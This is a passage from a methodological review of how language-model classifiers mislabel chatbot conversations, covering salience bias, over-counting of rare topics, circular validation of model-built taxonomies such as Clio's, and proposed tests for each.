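The company would report 8% instead of 5%, even though the classifier labels 97% of the conversations correctly and its κ is about 0.75, well above what OpenAI's topic classifier scored on WildChat. The total is too high because all 30 mistakes are false positives, with no false negatives to offset them.

Whether the published 8% is too high depends on what the reader wants to know. Health comes up in 15% of conversations, so 8% is much too low as a count of conversations that mention it at all. But 8% is too high as a share of the text if all conversations are equally long and each side question takes up a tenth of its conversation, because health then makes up only 6%.

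### How a side topic becomes the label

Many classifiers have to give each conversation a single label. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied OpenAI's instructions to Australian conversations in WildChat and acknowledges that one dominant label may simplify conversations with several goals. A single label doesn't favour striking topics by itself, since a side question about fonts could determine the label just as easily. But if the instructions don't define the main topic, the model may choose the most important one instead of the longest. For example, it may label a long conversation about the tone of an email by a brief question about mixing pills and alcohol, which many people would agree matters more.

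OpenAI's Signals series avoids much of this problem because it samples messages instead of conversations. Eight of the café owner's nine messages would count towards writing and one towards health, which is about the right proportion. But the classifier receives earlier messages as context, so an alarming message could still affect the label of a harmless one that follows it.

Summaries are another source of bias. Tamkin and colleagues found that when Clio's summaries of long conversations left out requests, they usually kept the more harmful ones. This is direct evidence of salience bias, but it comes from very few cases. Raters rejected only about nine of the 200 summaries, and the paper doesn't give the number that fit this pattern. Harmful requests are also only one kind of striking content, and the raters' review doesn't show whether a summary would keep a worried question about a pill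 and leave out one about rent.

The wording of a classifier's instructions can also make an alarming label more likely. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how language models handle mental-health crises, instructs the classifier to decide whether a conversation reflects "a possible mental health crisis" and, if so, which kind. A model might well label the conversation with the café owner a crisis, since the café owner has not slept for days and wants to take a pill after drinking wine. If the same model were told to identify the user's overall request, it would probably mention the email. The first instruction makes sense for a safety system, which should err on the side of caution, but the resulting labels would be a poor basis for estimating how many people are in crisis.

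A classifier may flag a conversation because it contains alarming words, even when its purpose is harmless. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which mention swords and damage. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain personal details. Tamkin and colleagues identified these mistakes by comparing the flags with another model's ratings, so a person might disagree that some of them were mistakes.

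*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent false positives from a model that labelled concepts in biomedical text. About 18 were correct labels missing from the answer key. Trigger words accounted for only about 11, while in about 59 the model applied a label that the evidence only partly supported. The sample came from only 20 passages, but it suggests that removing alarming words would still leave many false positives.

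### What people found when they checked the labels

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched descriptions such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". For descriptions involving harm, the researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10 as matches. Two of them read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%).

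These results don't prove that the model over-counted either category, because it may also have missed some messages. The 133 messages flagged as violent exceed the true number only if the model caught more than 62% of the violent messages. For suicidal thoughts, the threshold is 85%. The strict cutoff makes misses more likely, and Moore and colleagues point out that people use many euphemisms for suicide, so the true number of suicidal messages could be higher than 81.

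Another of their tests gives better evidence of over-counting. For each of the 28 descriptions in the study, people labelled ten random messages without seeing the model's answers. Across these 280 checks, the model found a match 49 times and the human majority 25 times. If the majority was right, 30 of the model's matches were wrong and it missed six.

But the model also over-applied dull labels. The researchers also checked ten messages per description that the model had flagged. In the two samples combined, people agreed with the model on eight of the ten messages it flagged for suicidal thoughts, but on only three of the nine it flagged as the chatbot just restating what the user had said. Twenty messages per description is a small test, but the model seems more prone to over-applying labels in general than to over-applying striking ones in particular. The instructions may have encouraged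 this by asking the model to extract all instances of one named condition at a time.

People sometimes make the same mistakes as classifiers. In one message, a chatbot told a user to "blow up fake worlds for fun". The model labelled this as helping the user commit violence, and one of the three human raters agreed. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and they recommend caution about any proportion from such a classifier.

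*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap, but the two figures it compares measure different things. The paper reports that computational methods flagged 72% of the conversations in one dataset as assignment-related, while people identified only 7%. According to its table of results, the 72% is an average score, not a share of conversations. GPT-5 read each conversation as a whole and rated it from 0 to 1 on four signs of assignment work, such as copied questions and urgency, and the weighted average was 0.72. The 7% is the share of conversations that people rated above the lowest point on a five-point scale.

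The two figures therefore don't show a tenfold over-count. When Kobler and colleagues put the ratings for all their datasets on the same five-point scale, the models still averaged much higher than people (3.00 versus 1.49).

The students in the 72% dataset were using a tool that quizzed them on past exam questions. GPT-5's instructions listed numbered questions, words such as "calculate" and jumps between unrelated topics as signs of assignment work. A practice quiz could easily contain all three. The human raters seem to have recognised that the students were testing themselves. Homework is not a striking topic, so the study is better evidence that classifiers misjudge purpose because of surface features than that they over-count alarming subjects.

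Kobler and colleagues also tested two ways of having GPT-5 rate whether students were exploring ideas or just seeking answers in the same conversations. GPT-5 matched the human rating in 72% of conversations when it judged each exchange separately, and in only 19% when it judged whole conversations. The two methods calculated their scores differently, but the result suggests that classifiers should label smaller pieces of a conversation where possible.

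The rule for counting flags can matter as much as the model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, ran an LLM judge four times on each session. At first, psychologists reviewed every session that the judge flagged at least once but the chatbot's own safety classifier did not flag. This produced more false alarms than they could handle, so the researchers raised the threshold to three flags out of four. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a harmless session 5% of the time, independently in each run. Requiring one flag would catch 18.5% of harmless sessions, while requiring three would catch about 0.05%. Real runs tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but a company could still change its published total substantially without changing the model.

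### Errors towards bland categories

Some classifiers under-count striking topics. OpenAI's topic classifier under-labelled self-expression on WildChat, although that category includes many of the most personal conversations. By contrast, the classifier in the four-country study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, over-labelled "expressing", a category that overlaps with self-expression.

*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) found that models were strongly biased towards bland labels when classifying Bengali social media posts. On average, they missed about 37 of the 46 posts in the sample that people had identified as hateful, and about 26 of the 35 identified as sarcastic, choosing labels such as "No", "Neutral" or "Other" instead. Hatred is striking, so classifiers don't always over-count striking topics. The models' weaker grasp of Bengali may explain some of these misses, but including a safe default label also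 makes it easy to avoid a difficult judgment.

Strict instructions can have a similar effect. In *MATCHA* (2026), a model searched Chinese social media for posts with explicit evidence that the writer had a mental-health condition. Human reviewers found 12 false positives among 100 accepted posts and 18 misses among 100 rejected ones. Many of the false positives were educational posts or posts by caregivers, which use the same vocabulary as a patient's own account. The misses more often involved indirect references to the writer's condition or weak mentions of medication. The classifier therefore over-counted posts with obvious words relative to those without them.

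Clio's results also include both kinds of error. Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Reviewers who rejected the title of a group of flagged conversations did so most often because it described the harm too generically. A harmful request can therefore appear in one of Clio's summaries but not be evident from the group's title.

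For some emotional categories, people disagree too much to tell whether a model over-counts. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026), a model labeled the kinds of support that chatbots gave. It applied the label "validation" (affirming that the user's view is reasonable) more often than either of two human annotators did, but the annotators' agreement with each other on this label was only κ = 0.16.

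*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, reports that Gemini 3 Flash often labelled corrections and simple agreement as emotional validation. Two of the researchers had labelled the same 300 exchanges. The precision and recall figures imply that Gemini over-counted validation by one researcher's standard, using the label about 1.5 times as often, but under-counted it by the other's, using it about 0.7 times as often.

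### Rare categories can grow without salience bias

Striking categories are often rare, and even a small false-positive rate inflates the measured share of a rare category. This also happens with rare topics that aren't striking. In the earlier example, the published share of landlord disputes was almost three times the true share.

Even when a classifier makes few mistakes, a large share of its flags can be wrong. In Moore and colleagues' study, the model wrongly flagged 51 messages as violent. These made up more than a third of its flags for violence, but fewer than three in every 10,000 user messages, assuming about half of the 391,562 messages came from users.

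A high rate of false alarms for suicide or violence is therefore not enough to show salience bias. Researchers would need to compare it with the rate for a dull category that is equally rare and well defined. Rarity also makes testing harder. *Who's in Charge?* did only limited validation of its classifiers for disempowerment that had actually occurred, because it found so few cases.

A classifier can also under-count a rare topic by applying its label too rarely. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compared a model's totals with the true totals for 20 topics in Reuters news stories. One version of the model over-counted oil and livestock but under-counted grain and several rare commodities.

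### Tests that need no private text

Researchers can measure salience bias directly by planting a side topic in synthetic conversations. They could start with several hundred conversations, each with one clear main topic, such as a letter to a landlord, and make two versions of each. One version would include a striking side question, such as whether it is safe to take a sleeping pill after wine. The other would include a dull question of the same length in the same place, such as how to save the letter as a PDF.

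Suppose the classifier labels 30% of the conversations according to the striking question and 10% according to the dull one. The 10% measures how often any side topic determines the label, and the extra 20 percentage points are due to the striking content. Without the dull version, researchers could mistake ordinary labeling errors for salience bias.

The researchers should also vary the length and position of the side question. If a one-message side question changes the label as often as a four-message one, length has little effect. If the label changes mostly when the side question comes last, the classifier may be giving more weight to recent messages, in which case a dull question would produce the same result. For a system like Clio, they should check the summaries as well as the labels, to find out whether the main topic is lost before the conversations are sorted.

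This result can't be used directly to correct figures for private data, because the error depends on how common side questions are. In the worked example, 10% of conversations had a side question about health and 30% of those changed label, which added three percentage points. If 2% of private conversations had such a question, the same classifier would add 0.6 points. Invented side questions may also be easier to separate from the main topic than real ones, so repeating the test with real messages inserted into conversations that users have agreed to share would be useful.

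Researchers can isolate the effect of vocabulary by testing pairs of messages that differ in wording but not in purpose. "This deadline is killing me, please shorten my report" and "This deadline is very tight, please shorten my report" should get the same label. So should "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" and the same question with "stop" in place of "kill". If 40 of 500 pairs move into an alarming category when the wording becomes more dramatic and 10 move out, the wording adds a net six percentage points on this test. Researchers should also write pairs with nearly the same words but different purposes, such as a question about an overdose from a novelist and from someone in distress. Otherwise, a classifier that ignores alarming words could do well on the test while missing the person in distress.

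Another test is to let the classifier give several labels and estimate how much of the conversation each one covers. For the café owner, the right answer would be about 89% writing and 11% health. If the classifier gives these shares correctly but chooses health when it is allowed only one label, the single-label rule caused the error. If it gives health 60%, the model is overestimating the health topic. Synthetic conversations suit this test because the researchers decide how long each topic lasts.

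Every test should also compare the total for each label with the true total. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, reports these differences alongside agreement scores because its municipal partners need to know whether a classifier inflates the rate of hostile posts. In the worked example, this comparison would show that the classifier counted 80 health conversations when there were 50, which is not apparent from its 97% accuracy. The margin of error on this three-point difference would be about 1.1 points with 1,000 labelled conversations, but about 2.7 points with 149, the size of OpenAI's test on WildChat. At that size, the over-count would be barely distinguishable from chance.

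## Whether a set of categories made by a model can confirm itself

Comparing a classifier's totals with the true totals is useful only if the categories are good. In discovery systems such as Clio, a model proposes the categories, sorts the conversations into them and names the groups. Researchers may then have a model write the test conversations and judge how well the names fit. If they use the same model or a similar one throughout, every step relies on the same assumptions about which topics exist and where one ends and the next begins.

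A model's taxonomy can confirm itself when the same assumptions shape both the categories and the tests. Suppose a model treats every letter about rent as housing, including a café owner's email about shop rent. When researchers ask it for test conversations about housing, it writes some about shop leases and later sorts those into housing too. When they ask it to judge whether the category's name fits the contents, it says yes. The model passes every test, but its totals will understate how much small businesses rely on the assistant.

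Parts of this chain are common practice. In *TnT-LLM*, which Microsoft applied to Bing Copilot, a model writes the taxonomy and then labels the examples that train a smaller, cheaper classifier. Comparing the classifier with those labels would only measure how well it copies the model. *TnT-LLM* used both human evaluation and automatic measures.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

A classifier is reliable if it gives the same answer each time and valid if it gives the right answer. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, Shah, White and colleagues (2023) warned of a feedback loop when a model both creates and applies a taxonomy, and they brought in people to break it. GPT-4 proposed five categories from conversations with Bing Chat (later called Bing Copilot): information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and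 leisure.

Two people using these categories agreed on the label for only three of the first ten conversations. They had trouble separating information retrieval from learning. One tended to label factual questions, such as whether Washington state has an income tax, as learning. After the researchers had GPT-4 add examples of what each category excludes, disagreement fell to 20%.

When GPT-4 labelled another 124 conversations five times, the runs agreed with a κ of 0.85. Two people agreed with each other at 0.76. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority at 0.72, although the paper's table of answers implies about 0.66. Shah and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's labels were better than the human ones because GPT-4 was more consistent and did not speculate about what users planned to do next.

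Consistency is not a good reason to prefer GPT-4, though avoiding speculation may be. People labelled 42 of the conversations as learning, and GPT-4 labelled 12 of those as information retrieval. If these were mistakes, GPT-4 could repeat them in every run and still get a high consistency score. Overall, GPT-4 labelled 29% of the conversations as learning, while people labelled 34% that way.

### When a system and its judge share assumptions

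Research on search engines shows how much a circular test can inflate a score. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, studied systems from a 2024 search competition that used Umbrela, a tool that rates each document's relevance with a language model. They used Umbrela to reorder every system's results, then scored the new order with both Umbrela's ratings and people's. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's ratings but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's. The two sets of ratings gave opposite orders for 18% of system pairs, more than twice the share before the reordering.

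The reordering also improved the results by people's ratings, so Umbrela was useful as part of a search system even though it could no longer test that system fairly. The same may be true of a model that sorts conversations well. But ranking documents is a different task from naming topics, so the gap may not be the same size.

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating written reports, warns that researchers can create this circularity by accident when a system and its judge share an underlying model or have similar instructions. Its method withstood a test for circularity when the judge came from a different family of models and had to base its decisions on source documents.

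*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that using a model to judge model output is inherently circular, so neither a better model nor calibration can fix it. This is a good objection to checking one model with more models. But if people label conversations without seeing the model's answers and the model matches them, their agreement is independent evidence for the model's labels, however the model produced them.

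Shah and colleagues' results also suggest that different models do not always share the same assumptions. GPT-4 agreed less with two small open models, Mistral (κ = 0.63) and Hermes (κ = 0.57), than with people. If the models had misunderstood the categories in the same way, they should have agreed with each other more. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human labels were majority labels, which are more reliable than a single labeller's.

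Clio's score of 94% can't show whether Clio would invent good categories, because people wrote the categories used in that test and supplied them in advance. When Clio ran on the concerning conversations without supplied categories, it put the largest share of the requests for advice on academic cheating in a category called "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". Claude had written those conversations from a very similar label, so this sensible result mainly shows that Claude can recover the label it was given.

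Tests that don't use a language model can also be circular. Clio and Urania group conversations by their embeddings, and researchers often use the same embeddings to measure how compact and well separated the groups are. Cohen and colleagues point out that such scores are likely to look good even if the groups have no practical use.

### Clio's concern scores

Tamkin and colleagues treated one model's judgment, Claude's concern ratings, as ground truth when they looked for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They compared the average rating of each Clio group with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71 across groups. A group with high ratings but few flags might contain harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed, and low ratings with many flags might indicate false alarms.

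The comparison is not purely circular, because the researchers trusted the ratings only after these had ranked 200 conversations much as people did. It can show where the ratings and the classifiers disagree, but not which is right, and it can't detect mistakes that both make. For example, if both miss requests for drugs written in new slang, that group of conversations will have low ratings and few flags, so nobody will have a reason to look at it.

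Group averages can also hide disagreement about individual conversations. Suppose Claude rates 10 of the 100 conversations in a group as concerning, and the safety classifiers flag 10 different ones. The totals match, even though the two methods disagree about which conversations are harmful in all 20 cases. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which two sets of judgments ranked the systems identically, but agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12 on one measure.

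Some disagreements are easy to settle from a group's title. The classifiers flagged many conversations in a group about choosing profile pictures and headshots, a topic few people would consider harmful. Other cases require someone to read the text. In a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, the classifiers flagged 60% of conversations, and no one can tell from the title whether the other 40% broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio's outputs are leads for further investigation. The comparison works well for finding such leads, but it would be a poor way to estimate the classifiers' error rates.

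### Full coverage and categories made without data

A classifier that must assign every conversation to a category from a closed list will reach 100% coverage however bad the list is, so full coverage doesn't show that the taxonomy is complete. Adding "Other" to the list helps only if the model uses it when no other category fits.

Shah and colleagues' work shows that full coverage proves little. In a second study, they had GPT-4 build a new taxonomy from 1,000 search queries and chat requests, with categories for advice, creation, information retrieval, learning and leisure. They told GPT-4 to label anything that did not fit as "Other". It never used that label, either on those 1,000 items or on another 16,987, and the researchers took this as a sign that the taxonomy covered all the important concepts.

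The new list had no category for problem solving, a category GPT-4 had applied to about 10% of the conversations in the first study. People presumably still asked Bing to do calculations, so GPT-4 must have put those requests in other categories. With the earlier list, GPT-4 had used "Other" only once in 124 conversations. Both lists seemed to cover nearly everything, so coverage could not show which was better.

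*Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (2024) later applied the Bing taxonomy to ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its annotators had to add categories for seeking creativity, asking for advice and using the model through a programming interface. Some of these uses may have been rare on Bing, which was mainly a search product.

A low "Other" share can even be a bad sign. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, tested model-made taxonomies of software engineering data, such as bug reports. "Other" was the right label for some irrelevant items in their data, so they treated it as an ordinary category and did not report coverage.

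A model can also produce a plausible taxonomy without any data, as Calliope does when its privacy filter removes every keyword. Cohen and colleagues say the resulting topics can still be meaningful, and they are probably right. A model asked what people do with an assistant would probably list programming, writing, health and schoolwork, and most real conversations would fit one of these.

Calliope would then sort the real conversations into those topics and publish their sizes. Only the sizes would depend on the data, so a use that the model did not expect would have no category of its own. A reader can't tell from a sensible list of topics whether the system discovered them. The number of topics doesn't come from the data either, because Calliope's instructions specify exactly how many the model should propose.

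### Whether repeated runs find the same categories

If a system discovers its categories in the data, it should find roughly the same ones when it runs again. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, tested this on customer feedback. They asked eight recent models three questions about the same 100 records, such as the top five reasons for giving feedback, and requested ten answers to each. They measured the change between two answers as

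theme churn = 1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂)

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers and *M* is the number of themes that match. If two lists of five themes have two in common, churn is 0.6.

Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so even the most consistent model changed more than half of its themes. But the result depends heavily on how similar two names must be to count as a match. In another set of runs, Claude Fable 5's churn was 0.55 under the standard rule, 0.36 under a looser one and 0.81 under a stricter one. Asking for only the top few themes probably raises churn too, since a theme that drops from fifth place to sixth can fall off the list.

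A fixed taxonomy made the answers much more stable. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn fell from 0.77 to 0.10 when the system used stored themes and labels. The counts for themes that appeared in both answers never changed, because the system was looking up labels it had already assigned. Bagal and colleagues stress that they measured stability and not correctness, and that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back. A company that rebuilds its taxonomy every month could therefore report a new use of its assistant when only the model's choice of categories had changed.

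Broad categories of conversation seem more stable. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4, Mistral and Hermes each build a five-category taxonomy ten times, using a random 80% of the conversations each time. Most runs produced the five categories GPT-4 had originally proposed. Applying the churn formula to the published counts gives about 0.20 between GPT-4's runs and 0.21 across all 30 runs, so changing the model made almost no difference.

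This agreement could mean that the categories are really present in the data, or that the three models would propose similar categories for any search assistant. Categories as general as "learning" would also fit almost any collection. The researchers merged some differently named categories by hand, and any two samples shared about 80% of their conversations. More detailed subcategories varied more between models, although fixing the top level made them more consistent.

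Processing more data may also make the categories more consistent between runs. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) built a taxonomy of the reasoning styles of language models five times, updating each version with more examples. The early versions differed, but after the sixth update most features appeared in at least four of the five runs.

Stability and agreement with human categories are related, but not closely. Nakashima and colleagues compared model-made taxonomies with eight written by software researchers. The model-made taxonomies covered most of the human categories, with scores of 0.87 to 0.90 out of 1 for the better method. But the measure doesn't penalise extra categories, and that method tended to produce overly complex taxonomies. The published human taxonomies may also have been in the models' training data. When several models applied the model-made taxonomies, they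 agreed more on those whose structure was closer to the human version, with a correlation of 0.46.

### Evidence from outside the model

The best evidence that Clio can find something real comes from its use against abuse. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but authorised staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Clio also grouped accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and an investigation again found coordinated abuse.

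In both cases, people confirmed the finding by examining the accounts, not by asking a model whether the group made sense. But Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious groups turned out to be harmless, or how much coordinated abuse Clio missed. Nearly identical requests from many accounts are also probably easier to group than ordinary conversations, which blend into one another. Only the safety version of Clio lets staff trace a group to its accounts, so nobody can confirm the topics from a research run this way.

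Clio's results on public data are more relevant to ordinary topics. If its categories had reflected only Claude's priors, they should have been much the same for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Instead, Clio found different main uses in each dataset, and anyone can check this by reading the conversations.

People can also help earlier, by writing some or all of the categories. For *Search Arena* (2025), a study of assistants that search the web, annotators wrote the categories and tried them on 100 prompts before GPT-4.1 labelled the rest. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, combined categories a model found in WildChat with others from product managers. The managers added knowledge of the product, but a common workplace use could still be missing if it was rare in WildChat and the managers had not thought of it.

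A taxonomy can also be useful without being the only correct one. The café owner's email could reasonably go under housing or small business, and a product team may need different categories from a safety team. A published share therefore depends on the chosen categories as well as on what users do. If programming is the largest use under one reasonable taxonomy and writing is the largest under another, readers can't learn much from either ranking about what people do most.

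### Tests that could expose a self-confirming taxonomy

Researchers have tried some of the possible tests on chatbot conversations, but several remain proposals.

| Test | Use on chatbot conversations |
|---|---|
| Remove a true category | Proposal |
| Use data with a known but unusual structure | Proposal; Tamkin and colleagues used familiar topics |
| Compare with a taxonomy made without data | Proposal |
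| Have different models build taxonomies | Shah and colleagues compared lists of categories but not how they divided conversations |
| Track the share labelled "Other" | Shah and colleagues measured it but did not follow it over time |
| Have people find an intruder | Proposal; Cohen and colleagues used LLM judges on other kinds of short text |

Researchers could run the removal test by deleting "financial planning and investment" from the 20 categories supplied to Clio and adding "Other". If the categories are equal in size, about 970 synthetic conversations would no longer have a matching category. A good system would put most of them in "Other". If it put 700 in a business category instead, that category's share would rise from 5% to 8.6%, and the published totals would not reveal the mistake. Researchers could also remove the financial conversations and let the system create its own categories.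 If a finance category still appeared, the model would have invented it.

Researchers could use data with an unusual mix of topics to test whether a system's categories reflect the data or the patterns its model learned in training. For example, they could build a collection in which no conversations are about programming and a fifth are about beekeeping. The system should create a category for beekeeping. If it files those conversations under general advice instead, it may be relying on the learned patterns.

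Comparing taxonomies requires a measure that works when their categories have different names. The adjusted Rand index is one such measure, based on how two taxonomies group every pair of conversations. The taxonomies agree on a pair if both put the two conversations in the same category or both put them in different categories. The index then corrects for chance agreement with the same formula as kappa.

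Suppose one model puts three letters to landlords in one group and three questions about business finance in another. A second model makes the same groups, except that it puts one of the letters, from a café owner, with the finance questions. For 10 of the 15 pairs, or 0.667, the models agree on whether the two items belong together. Chance agreement is 0.507, so the index is (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.32. An index of 1 means identical groups, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

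Researchers should compare taxonomies with similar numbers of categories. If one model finds ten equally sized topics and another divides each of them into ten equally sized subtopics, the adjusted Rand index is only about 0.17, even though the two taxonomies are consistent.

The index is most informative when there is a baseline taxonomy made without data. Suppose two models build taxonomies from the same conversations, and the two resulting groupings have an index of 0.60. One of the models then writes a taxonomy without reading any conversations and sorts the same conversations into it. If this third grouping also has an index of about 0.60 with the first two, the agreement between the first two is no evidence that either model discovered anything. The categories might still be good, because people may use assistants much as the model expects. If the third grouping's index with the first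 two is only 0.20, the data clearly influenced the categories.

A rise in the share of conversations labelled "Other" could be an early sign of a new use, but before tracking that share, researchers need to know how readily the classifier uses the label. They could test it on 200 conversations that fit none of its categories. If it labels only 40 of them "Other", it catches a fifth of such conversations. A published "Other" share of 1% would then mean that about 5% of conversations don't fit, assuming the classifier rarely uses the label by mistake.

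The intruder test comes from Jonathan Chang and colleagues, who in 2009 asked people to find the word that did not belong in a topic. Cohen and colleagues, who adapted it for LLM judges, warn that the scores depend on group size, because the texts in a large group may have less in common. A system could therefore score higher by making smaller groups.

For conversations, people could try to spot the intruder among originals that users had agreed to share. The intruders would come from both distant and neighbouring groups. Suppose people find a Python question among five tenants' letters 98% of the time, but find a café owner's letter about rent only 25% of the time. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The system has then separated housing from programming in a way that people recognise, but its line between housing and small business is close to arbitrary. The company could publish one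 combined share for housing and small business.
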